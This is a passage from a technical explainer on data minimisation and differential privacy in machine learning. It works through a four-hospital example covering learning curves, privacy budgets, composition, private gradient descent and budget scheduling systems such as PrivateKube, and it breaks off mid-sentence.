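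Measurement error is also a problem for small federations. If the hospitals test their model on 1,000 confirmed cases and it catches 84% of them, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice their threshold. Testing every version on the same patients and fitting a curve through all the results both reduce the noise, but Shanmugam and colleagues found that their estimates were noisier on smaller datasets. The method also works only if the test patients are representative.

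### Fewer details about each person

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) objected in *From Principle to Practice* that removing records offers no privacy to the people whose records remain. They worked on vertical minimisation instead. In their procedure, an organisation first collects a small, well-protected sample in full detail. An algorithm uses this sample to find coarser categories that still allow good predictions but make the original values hard to work out. From then on, the organisation asks everyone only for these coarser categories, both to train the model and to use it.

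One test used US census data and a model that predicts whether someone has a job. The algorithm reduced the 196 possible values of the 16 attributes to 34 categories, which raised the model's error rate by one percentage point. Ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry, were each reduced to a single category, so there would have been no reason to ask about them. Everyone aged 20 to 63 went into one group.

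That age group would be useless to the hospitals, because the disease their model predicts may be far more common at 60 than at 25. The savings depend on what the model predicts, and the legal rule works the same way. Norway's tax authority, for example, reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for detecting errors in tax returns. The Dutch tax authority was fined €2.75 million in a case where its model for detecting childcare benefit fraud used applicants' citizenship, although knowing whether they were residents would have worked just as well.

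### Deciding value by value

Different patients may need to supply different things. A kidney test might settle the prediction for one patient and add nothing for another. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, therefore treat every cell of the table as a separate decision. Let B be a grid with a 1 for each value the controller keeps and a blank for each value it removes. The problem is then to

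minimise the number of 1s in B, subject to loss(model trained on the kept values) − loss(model trained on everything) ≤ α,

where the loss measures how wrong a model is on the original data, and α is the largest deterioration the controller will accept. Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic table. With 10,000 patients and 20 attributes there are 200,000 cells, hence 2^200,000 possible grids, and testing each one means training a model. Ganesh and colleagues used approximate methods, such as an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly alters the best grids found so far.

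On a bank's telemarketing records, keeping 18.75% of the values lowered accuracy by 2%, and keeping 6.25% lowered it by 5%. Ganesh and colleagues ran the evolutionary algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the values each time, and the selections had surprisingly little in common, with no two overlapping by more than 25.51%. If overlap means the share of one selection that also appears in the other, two random quarters of the table would overlap by about as much.

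In a legal argument, a controller may be able to show that it needs about a quarter of the values, but not that it needs any particular one. If a customer asked why her bank had to keep her income, or a patient asked why her hospital had to keep her blood pressure, the answer might be that someone else's would have worked equally well.

### Good averages that hide bad losses

The formulas so far mostly limit the average loss. Suppose the hospitals drop 4,000 records and the share of cases they catch falls from 85% to 84%. If patients over 85 make up 5% of cases, they could account for the whole drop, with detection in their group falling from, say, 70% to 50%.

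Biega and colleagues tested two definitions of data minimisation. Global minimisation uses the least data per user that keeps the average loss below a limit, while per-user minimisation requires every user's loss to stay below it. When the system used less data, the distribution of errors across all users barely changed, but some users' recommendations became much worse. The researchers could not reliably predict which users would be affected from features such as the number of films a user had rated.

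A strict per-user rule therefore permits much less minimisation, and a few unusual people can determine how much data everyone has to provide. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), a later paper on recommender systems, argues that setting the same limit for every user may fit the legal principle poorly, because the system needs more data from some people than from others.

Giving people different limits also raises problems. Shanmugam and colleagues tried algorithms that request the ratings that seem most informative, and these took a large share of the data from a few users. They also found that about 20% of users got worse recommendations as the system collected more data, though part of that may be noise because they had few ratings to test each person's results. They recommend collecting data at random and then checking the results for individual users.

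Because the GDPR also requires data to be "adequate", the hospitals should check results for each patient group as well as the average. A loss of 20 points among patients over 85 could mean that at least the extra records for that group are necessary.

### Finding out before collecting everything

To show that 4,000 records were unnecessary, the hospitals have to compare a model trained with those records to one trained without them, which already uses the records. Ganesh and colleagues' method has the same problem because it starts from the complete table.

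A pilot study reduces the problem. In Staab and colleagues' census experiment, 3% of the data was enough to choose nearly the same categories as the full training set. That share may not be enough for a small federation, because the results got worse when the sample was very small. It would be over 6,700 people in one of their tests, which had more than 220,000 records, but only 300 of the hospitals' patients.

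A stopping rule also limits the damage, but how well it works depends on how well its curve fits. With an accurate curve, the controller stops within about one batch of the right point. In the invented example above, the wrong curve led the hospitals to use two extra batches. Smaller batches waste less data but require more retraining. The hospitals have an advantage over a company collecting data from scratch because they already hold the records for treatment. By experimenting, they risk using some records for training unnecessarily, but they can limit this by adding patients gradually instead of starting with all 10,000.

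### Redundancy that no single hospital can see

Even if each hospital followed these methods perfectly, the federation could still use too much data, because the value of one hospital's records depends on what the others have.

*Coordination on a Budget* (2026) analyses the redundancy that arises when parties select records separately. Suppose each hospital has a 50% chance of selecting a patient with a rare form of a disease, and the model needs only one such patient. The expected surplus is the expected number of these patients selected, minus the probability that at least one hospital selects one. With two hospitals, that is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With four, it is 2 − 0.94, or about 1.06. The paper proves that this redundancy never falls as more parties with the same selection habits join, and that a party with entirely different kinds of records adds none. A model usually needs more than one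 example of a rare condition, so the formula overstates the waste, but it does explain why a fifth hospital with unusual patients is easier to justify than one that resembles the first four.

Exact copies are easier to deal with. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each party uses a separate key server to turn its records into coded tags without revealing the records to that server. Identical records produce identical tags, so the training server can compare tags and let only one party train on each record. If that party loses its connection, another with a copy takes over. Earlier methods finished all the matching before training began and had to start again when a party dropped out. The new system cuts the recovery time by up to 93%.

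The system is meant mainly for duplicated text in the training data for language models, and it mainly looks for exact matches. Two hospitals' records of the same patient will rarely be identical, since her blood pressure, for example, may differ between visits. The hospitals could make the tags from her national health number instead. Matching tags would then show that both hospitals have records about her, but the second record might still contain something useful. This method would also miss two different patients with nearly identical histories, even if training on one of them would be enough.

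Adding one hospital's update at a time can reveal some of the redundancy across hospitals' data. To act on it, the hospitals need to share a learning curve and agree on who stops contributing when the curve flattens.

### Smaller datasets that still identify people

A minimised dataset is often not much safer if it leaks. In Biega and colleagues' experiment, user profiles cut to three randomly chosen ratings were still easy to recognise. On average, someone needed to know two well-chosen ratings to single out a user, compared with 1.55 when profiles held up to 100 ratings.

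Coarser categories protect individuals only if they are coarse enough. When Staab and colleagues reduced 223,531 census records to 17 categories across all attributes, about 52,000 people shared even the rarest combination of answers. With 33 categories, 44 people had a unique combination. The researchers also found that an attacker can learn more by combining two leaks that put the same people's data into different categories, so an organisation that keeps changing its age bands can weaken this protection.

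Ganesh and colleagues removed about 80% of the values from images of handwritten digits, then tested whether an attacker with the complete originals could match each one to its reduced version. For most of the minimisation algorithms, the attacker succeeded almost every time. The test gives the attacker a generous starting point, and someone who already has a patient's full record would learn mainly that she is in the dataset, plus anything their own copy lacked. But the results show that a record can remain very distinctive after most of its values are removed.

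A fairly simple remedy was to tell the algorithm to prefer removing features with many different values, such as phone numbers in an ordinary table. This cut the risk of re-identification by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. According to *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of systems that detect unusual events in video, much of the literature still concentrates on shrinking datasets and pays limited attention to measurable privacy risk. The study considers privacy leakage alongside accuracy when deciding what to keep.

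### No agreed measure

Six years after the first of these experiments, researchers still have no standard way to evaluate minimisation. The 2026 systematisation finds no consensus on how to measure usefulness or privacy, how to trade one off against the other, or which datasets to test on. It also concludes that "limited to what is necessary" is hard to apply when keeping much more data makes a model slightly more accurate. Learning curves cannot settle whether an alternative has to be equally good or only good enough, a question on which the legal sources also disagree.

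Methods of protecting patients' privacy can also conflict. Differential privacy usually requires more training data to reach the same accuracy, so a hospital that adds it to protect patients in the finished model may have a reason to include more of them. Deleting records can weaken privacy for the remaining patients, because training for just as long on fewer patients uses each one's records more often.

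A controller can also manipulate the result. Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a controller acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a great deal of personal data, then correctly show that the model needs it. An authority would have to ask how a model that needs less data performs. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) points out that even for a fixed model, an auditor generally doesn't know which inputs its decisions require, and the model may be using unimportant inputs as shortcuts.

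Nearly all the studies that try to minimise data have used tables or recommender data. Their methods suit the four hospitals, whose patients' ages and blood tests fit into columns. The studies offer much less guidance for phone users who train a language model together, because personal details are scattered through their messages and can't be removed by deleting a column.

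## The privacy budget as a limit on what a model reveals

A privacy budget can cover text messages as easily as a table of blood tests, because it applies to the results of training rather than to the contents of the records. It is based on differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006. A training procedure is differentially private if it is almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not it uses one particular person's data.

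### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let S be any set of models it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For the four hospitals, S might be the set of models that give a certain patient a risk above 90%. Suppose 2% of training runs without her record would produce such a model. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding her record can raise that to at most 5.4%, because e is about 2.72. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her record can't make any outcome much rarer either.

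If ε and δ are both 0, no patient's record can affect the probabilities, so the model learns nothing from the data. A larger ε allows each record more influence, and ordinary training has no finite ε. Because the inequality compares probabilities, it describes the training procedure, so nobody can determine ε from a finished model's weights.

The δ allows for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, show why it has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes their full record satisfies the definition once δ is greater than 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 patients. With δ = 10⁻⁶, an average of 0.01 of those patients would be identified in their worst-case calculation. Because δ has to be smaller for larger groups, a value that suits 10,000 patients would be too large for ten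 million phones. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives typical values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵.

### What ε lets an observer learn

Suppose someone wants to know whether the hospitals trained on a particular woman's record. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply their odds that the record was used by at most e^ε. The table shows the highest probability they could reach if they started at 1% or 50%.

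| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 96.8% | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing about whether someone is in the data. At ε = 1, the observer's suspicion can grow noticeably stronger but can't become a certainty. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows the observer to become nearly certain, even about someone they thought very unlikely to be in the data.

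A survey method from 1965 illustrates the middle of this range. Each person flips a coin before answering a sensitive question. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is "yes" say "yes" 75% of the time, compared with 25% for people whose true answer is "no". The ratio is three, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

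The same ε can have very different effects in other settings. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) extends the survey to a choice among 3,790 emoji. With ε = ln 3, people would give a false answer 99.92% of the time. To tell the truth 75% of the time, as in the yes-or-no survey, they would need an ε of about 9.3.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, express it as a constraint on an attacker's errors, from which it follows that

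share of members flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged + δ.

An attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of everyone else has a ratio of ten between the two rates. When δ is negligible, that ratio can't exceed e^ε, so the attack is impossible against any model trained with an ε below 2.3.

All these figures are upper bounds, and known attacks often fall far short of them. Noor and colleagues trained their four language models with ε set to 3, 5 and 8. At all three settings, their membership attack did about as well as guessing, and they extracted none of the planted email addresses and phone numbers. So ε = 8 may protect people well in practice, but the evidence for that is only that particular attacks failed. A better attack could succeed, while the bound at ε = 1 holds against any attack.

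An observer may care more about a patient's diagnosis than about whether she was in the data. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest deriving ε from a limit on how far a release may shift the odds on such a fact. In one of their examples, an agency lets the odds at most double when the observer has no prior reason to link the fact to participation. Changing a diagnosis is equivalent to removing one record and adding another, so the odds can shift by a factor of up to e^(2ε), and a limit of two requires an ε of about 0.35. Their method assumes that one person's presence or diagnosis tells the observer nothing about the other people in the data. They warn that this assumption can fail in small datasets or where people's records are related.

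No value of ε stops a model from revealing facts about people in general. If the hospitals' model shows that smokers are at high risk, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not she was ever a patient there. Differential privacy limits only the additional harm from including her record.

### Sensitivity and noise

Suppose the hospitals publish the number of patients who have the disease in May and again in June, and only one new patient joins in between. If the count rises from 1,200 to 1,201, anyone who knows that she joined also learns her diagnosis. Random noise can hide the difference. How much they need depends on the **sensitivity** of the result, which is the most that one person's record can change it:

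Δ = the largest possible value of |f(D) − f(D′)|.

For a count, Δ is 1. For the sum of all patients' blood pressures, Δ has no limit until the hospitals cap the readings. If they record every reading above 250 as 250, Δ is 250.

The **Gaussian mechanism** adds a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σΔ, where σ is called the noise multiplier. A standard formula, valid for ε below 1, is

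σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε just under 1, this gives 5.30, so the published count would typically be off by about five patients. It would be off by the same amount if the hospitals had a million patients, because the sensitivity of a count does not depend on the size of the dataset.

### Adding up the losses

If the hospitals published the same count a thousand times with fresh noise, anyone could average the noise away. The losses from separate releases therefore have to count towards one total. Under **basic composition**, both numbers simply add up:

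ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k and δ_total = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k.

Five analyses at ε = 0.1 exactly use up a privacy budget of 0.5. Three at 0.15 and two at 0.05 total 0.55, which exceeds it. Karmitsa and colleagues point out that exceeding the budget weakens the privacy guarantee by a known amount rather than suddenly exposing the data.

Basic composition is always valid but usually overestimates the privacy loss. It assumes the worst case for the same person in every release, although independent noise will hide that person better in some releases than in others. A refinement called advanced composition accounts for this variation. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 10, while advanced composition gives 6.3 but adds 10⁻⁶ to δ.

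Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a version that suits Gaussian noise better. The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is with someone's record than without it. This loss varies with the noise. **Zero-concentrated differential privacy**, or zCDP, limits its whole distribution with a single number, ρ. Roughly, the loss has to behave like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For the Gaussian mechanism,

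ρ = 1/(2σ²).

The ρ of several releases add up, and the total converts back to the usual form through

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the hospitals set a budget of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Since ln(10⁶) is about 13.8, they have to solve 1 = ρ + 2√(13.8ρ). The solution is √ρ = √14.8 − √13.8, or about 0.132, so ρ is about 0.0175. They can spend all of it on one release, with noise of

σ = 1/√(2 × 0.0175) ≈ 5.35 times the sensitivity.

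If the budget is split equally across ten releases, each gets a tenth of ρ, or 0.00175, and needs noise of about 16.9 times the sensitivity. That is √10, or about 3.2, times the noise needed for a single release. Under basic composition, each release would get ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and the standard formula would require noise of 57 times the sensitivity. For a count of 1,200 patients, the typical error would be 4.8% under basic composition and 1.4% when splitting ρ, with the same overall privacy guarantee.

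Even this calculation is somewhat pessimistic. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes the conversion from ρ to ε as fairly tight but not optimal. An exact calculation for a single Gaussian release gives about 4.2 times the sensitivity instead of 5.35.

Researchers are still improving such conversions. Chen and Pandey (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, convert ρ to μ, which compares the observer's task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. If we know only that a procedure's ρ is 0.0175, their formula gives a μ of at most 0.234, but if we also know that the procedure adds Gaussian noise, μ is 0.187. They also show that converting each release before adding up the losses gives a tighter result than converting the total. Two organisations that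 add identical noise could therefore report different budgets, depending on how they convert ρ.

### Private gradient descent

Training a model takes thousands of steps, and each one uses the data. If the hospitals trained normally and added noise only to the finished weights, the noise would have to cover the worst case, because nobody has a useful bound on how much one record can change the weights of a neural network. That much noise would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore limit each person's influence during training. If a single organisation held all 10,000 records, with one record per patient, a training step would go as follows.

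1. **Sample.** The organisation includes each patient in the batch with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The batch contains about 100 patients.
2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each sampled patient and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Shorter gradients stay as they are. The sensitivity of the sum is now C.
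3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, divides by 100 and uses the result to adjust the weights.
4. **Account.** It adds the privacy loss of this step to the running total.

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss considerably because a given patient is absent from 99 batches out of 100, and an observer doesn't know which ones. Sampling each patient with probability q multiplies the ε of a step by roughly q.

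The accounting method matters just as much. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps with a 1% sampling rate, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general composition theorem at the time gave ε = 9.34. Their own method, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail, gave ε = 1.26. The noise and the resulting model would be the same in both cases, so the new method did not make patients safer, but it allowed the researchers to prove a stronger privacy guarantee.

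The guarantee covers the noisy result of every step, so it holds even if an observer sees all the intermediate models as well as the final one. It also holds after any later processing that doesn't go back to the training records. The hospitals can compress the model, publish it or run it on a million new patients without using any more of the budget.

Neither clipping nor noise would be enough alone, because a single unclipped extreme record could outweigh any fixed amount of noise, and clipping without noise only slows memorisation. Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone on details that appeared 50 times in the training data. They extracted all of them from one model and 83% from another, compared with 62% from that second model with no protection. When they added noise at ε = 5, they extracted none in 9,600 attempts across the four models.

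A stated ε covers only the data that went through these noisy steps. If the hospitals start from a language model that someone else trained on web text, their guarantee does not cover that text. Cyffers warns that researchers can obtain a misleadingly small ε this way, particularly when the supposedly public data overlap with the private data.

### Clipping whole clients

In federated learning on phones, each client is one person, so it is natural to clip that person's whole contribution. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) adapted federated averaging to do this. The server picks users at random, and each phone shrinks its update, the total change in its weights, to a maximum length before returning it. The server then adds Gaussian noise to the average. *DP-LAC* (2026) calls this the de facto algorithm for differentially private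 federated learning.

McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on text from 763,430 users. With about 5,000 users per round, they matched the accuracy of ordinary training at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. They calculated that the same noise and number of users per round would give ε = 1.2 in a population of 100 million, because each user would take part far less often.

Google uses differential privacy with federated learning for its phone keyboard, Gboard. According to PyTorchKR's *Google의 TEE 기반 연합 학습(FL) 외부에서 검증 가능한 차등 프라이버시로 Gboard 모델* (2026), a new training system cut the ρ of an English next-word model from 0.641 to 0.215 without changing the main usability measures. The summary describes this as a budget about three times smaller, but at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the formula above gives an ε of 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one, less than a twofold reduction.

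Clipping each hospital's update as a whole wouldn't work for the four hospitals. The sum of four clipped updates can be at most four times the clipping limit, but a single release at ε = 1 needs noise of 5.35 times that limit, which would leave the model too noisy to be useful. The hospitals should instead clip each patient's gradient before summing the gradients. They must also decide whether each hospital adds its own noise or the server adds noise to the total, which affects the model's accuracy.

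### A patient with ten records

The definition protects whatever differs between D and D′, called the **unit of privacy**. This unit can be one record, one person's data or one institution's whole dataset, so an ε means little unless the unit is known.

Suppose the hospitals' table has one row per visit, and one patient has visited ten times. The hospitals clip the gradient of each row and report ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. This guarantee holds for any single visit, but removing the patient removes ten rows, which together can change the sum of the gradients by ten times the clipping limit.

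Bun and Steinke proved that a procedure with a loss of ρ for one record has a loss of k²ρ for a group of k records. This patient has 10 records, so her ρ is 100 × 0.0175 = 1.75, which converts to an ε of about 11.6. An observer could multiply their odds about her by up to 100,000, compared with 2.72 for a patient with one visit, so the guarantee is weakest for the patients who are ill most often. The general rule for groups under (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives ε = 10 but raises δ from one in a million to 0.22, which is too high to give useful protection.

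The hospitals can correct this by combining all of a patient's rows into one contribution and clipping it. They could also use at most one visit per patient, or keep all ten visits and add ten times as much noise. Combining the rows is usually the best choice for the patient with ten visits, because the model can still learn from all of them.

Limiting what a model reveals about a patient is harder when she has records at two hospitals. If each hospital clips her contribution separately, she can change the total by twice the limit. Her ρ is then four times as high, and a reported ε of 1 is about 2 for her. To prevent this, the hospitals have to identify the patients they share.

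Published privacy guarantees often cover only a small unit of data. The medical dialogue system in *PrivMedChat* (2026) protects single training examples by default, although the paper acknowledges that medical use may require protecting all of a patient's data as one unit. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counted separately. Someone described on many web pages therefore has a much weaker guarantee than ε = 2.

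Noor and colleagues clipped individual examples at ε = 5. For a phone number that appeared 50 times, the rule for groups would allow an ε of 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. They still couldn't extract any such phone numbers. The result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not explain it.

Choosing one person as the unit doesn't always settle who is protected. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that a chat or an email thread may concern several people. If the system assigns each message to its sender, a patient has no guarantee for what her sister writes about her illness. The guide also mentions hospitals that want protection for all their patients as a group. That would hide whether a hospital took part, but in a federation of four hospitals it would again require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

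### Two independent limits

The definition of differential privacy does not refer to the number of records or to necessity. Suppose the hospitals need 6,000 patients to reach their performance target, ignoring for now that noise may raise this number. They could then be in any of four positions.

| | Trained with ε = 1 | Trained without noise |
|---|---|---|
| **6,000 patients** | Only necessary records, and a bound on leakage | Only necessary records, but no bound on leakage |
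| **10,000 patients** | 4,000 unnecessary records, but a bound on leakage | 4,000 unnecessary records, and no bound on leakage |

*VaultGemma* used a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, and its developers detected no memorisation when they tested roughly a million passages from the training data. Stibbe and colleagues' overtrained medical model used data from only 1,000 patients and memorised every patient's random label.

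The two limits are logically independent, but a change made to meet one can affect the other. In Abadi and colleagues' example, a batch of 100 from 10,000 patients gives ε = 1.26. If the hospitals remove 4,000 patients whose data is unnecessary and change nothing else, each remaining patient's chance of being in a batch rises from 1% to 1.67%, and ε rises to about 2.1.

Drawing participants from a larger population can reduce the privacy loss. McMahan and colleagues calculated the loss from a million rounds of training with about a thousand users in each. With a million users in total, ε was 8.13, and with a billion it was 0.88. A strict privacy budget is therefore a reason to recruit more people, but data minimisation allows that only if their data are necessary.

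A privacy budget limits what a model reveals about its training data, not how much data is used in training. The word "budget" can mislead because it suggests a stock of data that training uses up. A budget of ε = 1 does not restrict a company to a small part of each person's data, and a hospital that has spent half its budget has not necessarily used half its records.

But a computation can read every record and use very little of the privacy budget. Each of the hospitals' ten noisy counts reads all 10,000 records and uses a tenth of their total ρ. A single exact figure computed from 20 patients, however, has no finite ε, so it exceeds any budget.

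A computation uses up privacy budget only for people whose records it could have used. If the cardiology and oncology departments each publish one result at ε = 1, and no patient attends both, the privacy loss for each patient is still 1 rather than 2. Some systems therefore give separate blocks of data their own budgets. Each budget still measures what the published results may reveal about the people in a block, not how much data the block contains, so a block of a million patients can have the same budget as a block of a thousand.

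When the hospitals have spent their whole budget, they still hold all 10,000 records and can keep using them to treat patients, but they can't release another result computed from those records without breaking their promise. Deleting the records wouldn't restore the budget, because the models they have already released would still reveal as much as before.

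## One budget shared by many models and many parties

Each released model uses up part of the privacy budget, so the budget limits how many models can use the same records, though it does not cap how many records one model uses.

Suppose each patient visits only once, and the hospitals sort one year's records into twelve monthly **data blocks**, each with its own budget of ε = 3. For simplicity, they ignore δ and add the ε values. Model A trains on all twelve months at ε = 1, and model B trains on months 7 to 12 at ε = 1.5.

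| | Each of months 1–6 | Each of months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 3 | 3 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 |
| Left over | 2 | 0.5 |

The team behind model C wants to use all twelve months at ε = 1, but that would bring the total for months 7 to 12 to 3.5, over the limit of 3. The team can use only months 1 to 6 at ε = 1 and give up the newer half of the records, or use all twelve months at ε = 0.5. The second option requires about twice as much noise and leaves no budget in months 7 to 12 for later models.

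The monthly losses do not add up to 36 over the year, because each patient's record is in only one block. No patient's total exceeds 3, however many models the hospitals train. The order of arrival matters. If C had come before B, C would have received all the budget it requested, and B would have had to accept ε = 1.

### Filters and odometers

The hospitals could do these sums in advance if they planned every model at the start. In practice, they will look at model A before deciding what to train next. If A predicts badly for patients over 85, they may give model B a larger ε. B's ε then depends on A's results, which depend on patients' data. Standard composition formulas assume the values of ε are fixed beforehand, so they don't automatically cover this case.

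A **privacy filter** deals with the problem by checking each proposed computation and refusing any that would exceed the budget. With simple addition, it approves computation k only if

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k ≤ the budget.

This rule is valid however the hospitals choose each next step. A **privacy odometer** reports an upper bound on the loss so far after each release, but does not stop the process. The probability that the true loss ever exceeds the reported bound must be at most δ.

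*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows that how well either tool works depends on the information available to it. The paper compares three levels of information: the plan written before the first release, the computations the hospitals actually run, and the questions and published results.

In one constructed case, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling for a computation that reveals the database. A filter that sees the chosen computation can stop just before it happens, and allows at least 631 releases on average. A filter that knows only the plan has to allow for a disaster in every round, and permits about one release. In another case, most rounds cost no privacy, and only the published result shows whether a loss occurred. A filter that sees the results allows at least 415 releases, compared with at most 1.54 for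 any filter that sees only the computations. (These averages leave out a tiny fraction δ of the longest runs.)

Odometers benefit similarly. In one case, an odometer that uses the results overstates the loss by no more than 2 on average, even when it is least accurate. For odometers that use only the computations, the overstatement keeps growing as the releases continue.

Taylor and colleagues designed these cases to make the differences as large as possible, so the hospitals should not expect hundreds of extra models. Using the results to decide when to stop is also risky, because that decision can reveal something about them. The paper proves that a filter relying only on the privacy loss so far and the computations still to come is unsafe unless it makes some decisions at random or is too cautious to be useful.

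There is some evidence of a more modest gain on real data. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (Pan, 2023) studies systems in which each person's device adds noise before sending anything. Suppose someone takes the coin-flip survey four times, with fresh coins, and answers yes, no, no, yes. Simple addition counts a privacy loss of 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, although the answers cancel out and an observer has learned nothing. Pan's filter counts only what the answers reveal, and it accepts a new question only if no possible answer could break the limit. Four regressions on healthcare data used less than 61% of the budget half the time. The hospitals couldn't use this filter directly, because they add noise to totals rather than to each patient's record.

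### How PrivateKube hands out a budget

A filter can block a model, but it doesn't determine which of several waiting models should run. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents PrivateKube, a system that makes this choice. It extends Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns computing jobs to machines, to allocate privacy budget alongside processors and memory.

A training task goes through three steps.

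1. **Claim.** The task names the blocks it wants and an ε for each. Model C's claim would be a list of twelve ones.
2. **Allocation.** The scheduler grants the whole claim or none of it, and the task cannot read any data until it has the grant. Luo and colleagues chose this rule partly because developers often tune a model for one particular ε.
3. **Consumption.** Before the model leaves the system, the task records how much budget it has spent. A task that stops early can return what it has not used.

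A task has to divide its ε among everything it does with the data. One example task uses a quarter of its ε for preparing text, half for training and a quarter for testing. PrivateKube relies on programmers to add as much noise as they claim to.

Ordinary schedulers are designed for resources that can be reused, such as a processor that is free again when a job ends, but the privacy budget that a model has used cannot be recovered. If PrivateKube made a block's whole budget available at once, a few large models could use all of it before other models arrived. PrivateKube therefore unlocks 1/N of a block's budget each time a new task asks for that block, until N tasks have asked.

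The scheduler then ranks the waiting tasks by their **dominant share**, which is the largest fraction of any one block's budget that a task wants:

dominant share of task i = the largest value, over all blocks j, of (task i's demand for block j) / (block j's budget).

The task with the smallest dominant share goes first. The hospitals' budget is 3 and N = 3, so each arriving task unlocks a budget of 1 in every block it requests. The results for the three models are as follows.

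- **Model A** asks for 1 in every month. Its arrival unlocks exactly that, so it runs.
- **Model B** asks for 1.5 in months 7 to 12. Its arrival unlocks another 1 there, which is too little, so it waits.
- **Model C** asks for 1 in every month and unlocks another 1. Months 1 to 6 now have 1 available, and months 7 to 12 have 2. C's dominant share is 1/3 and B's is 1/2, so C goes first and runs.

Months 7 to 12 then have a budget of 1 left each, so B will never get the 1.5 it requested. B has to compromise under PrivateKube's rule because it asked for more than a third of a block's budget, whereas C had to compromise when budget was allocated first-come, first-served.

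Luo and colleagues prove that a task starts immediately if it requests no more than this fair share and is among the first N tasks to request each of its blocks. Later tasks have no such guarantee, and someone has to choose N. They also prove that misstating a task's demand brings it no advantage.

### What the fairness rule achieves

In a simulation with a single block, three quarters of the tasks each needed 1% of the privacy budget and the rest each needed 10%. First come, first served completed 28 tasks, and a scheduler that divided the unlocked budget evenly among waiting tasks completed at most 38. PrivateKube's rule completed 100, the maximum possible, but all of them were 1% tasks, which left no budget for the models that needed 10%.

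Luo and colleagues also tested the system on 43.4 million Amazon reviews by 3.7 million people. About 15,000 tasks, a mix of language models and simple statistics, arrived over 50 simulated days. Each block had a rather loose budget of ε = 10. The number of tasks that ran depended heavily on the unit of privacy.

| What the budget protects | Tasks that ran | Gain over first come, first served |
|---|---|---|
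| One review | 13,800 | 67% |
| One person's reviews from one day | 10,400 | 75% |
| All of one person's reviews | 6,700 | 17% |

Rényi differential privacy, which adds up privacy losses more tightly than simple addition, also allowed more than 17 times as many tasks in a simulation and about 29% more on the Amazon data. It let some of the large models run on the Amazon data, where simple addition had allowed only small statistical tasks.

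Each task requested the fewest blocks it needed to reach a target accuracy at its chosen ε, and requests ranged from 1 to 500 blocks. A team that can't get a larger ε can therefore request more people's records instead, which conflicts with data minimisation.

### Fitting in more models

PrivateKube ranks tasks by dominant share, the largest fraction of any one block's budget that a task requests, and ignores how many blocks the task requests. Suppose one model needs 60% of the budget in each of three blocks, and three other models each need 70% of a different one of those blocks. The first model has the smallest dominant share, so it runs and leaves too little budget for the other three, which could all have run if it had been rejected.

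Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *DPack*, treat the choice as a packing problem. Let x_i be 1 if task i runs and 0 if it doesn't, w_i the value of the task, d_ij its demand for block j, and c_j the budget left in that block. The scheduler has to

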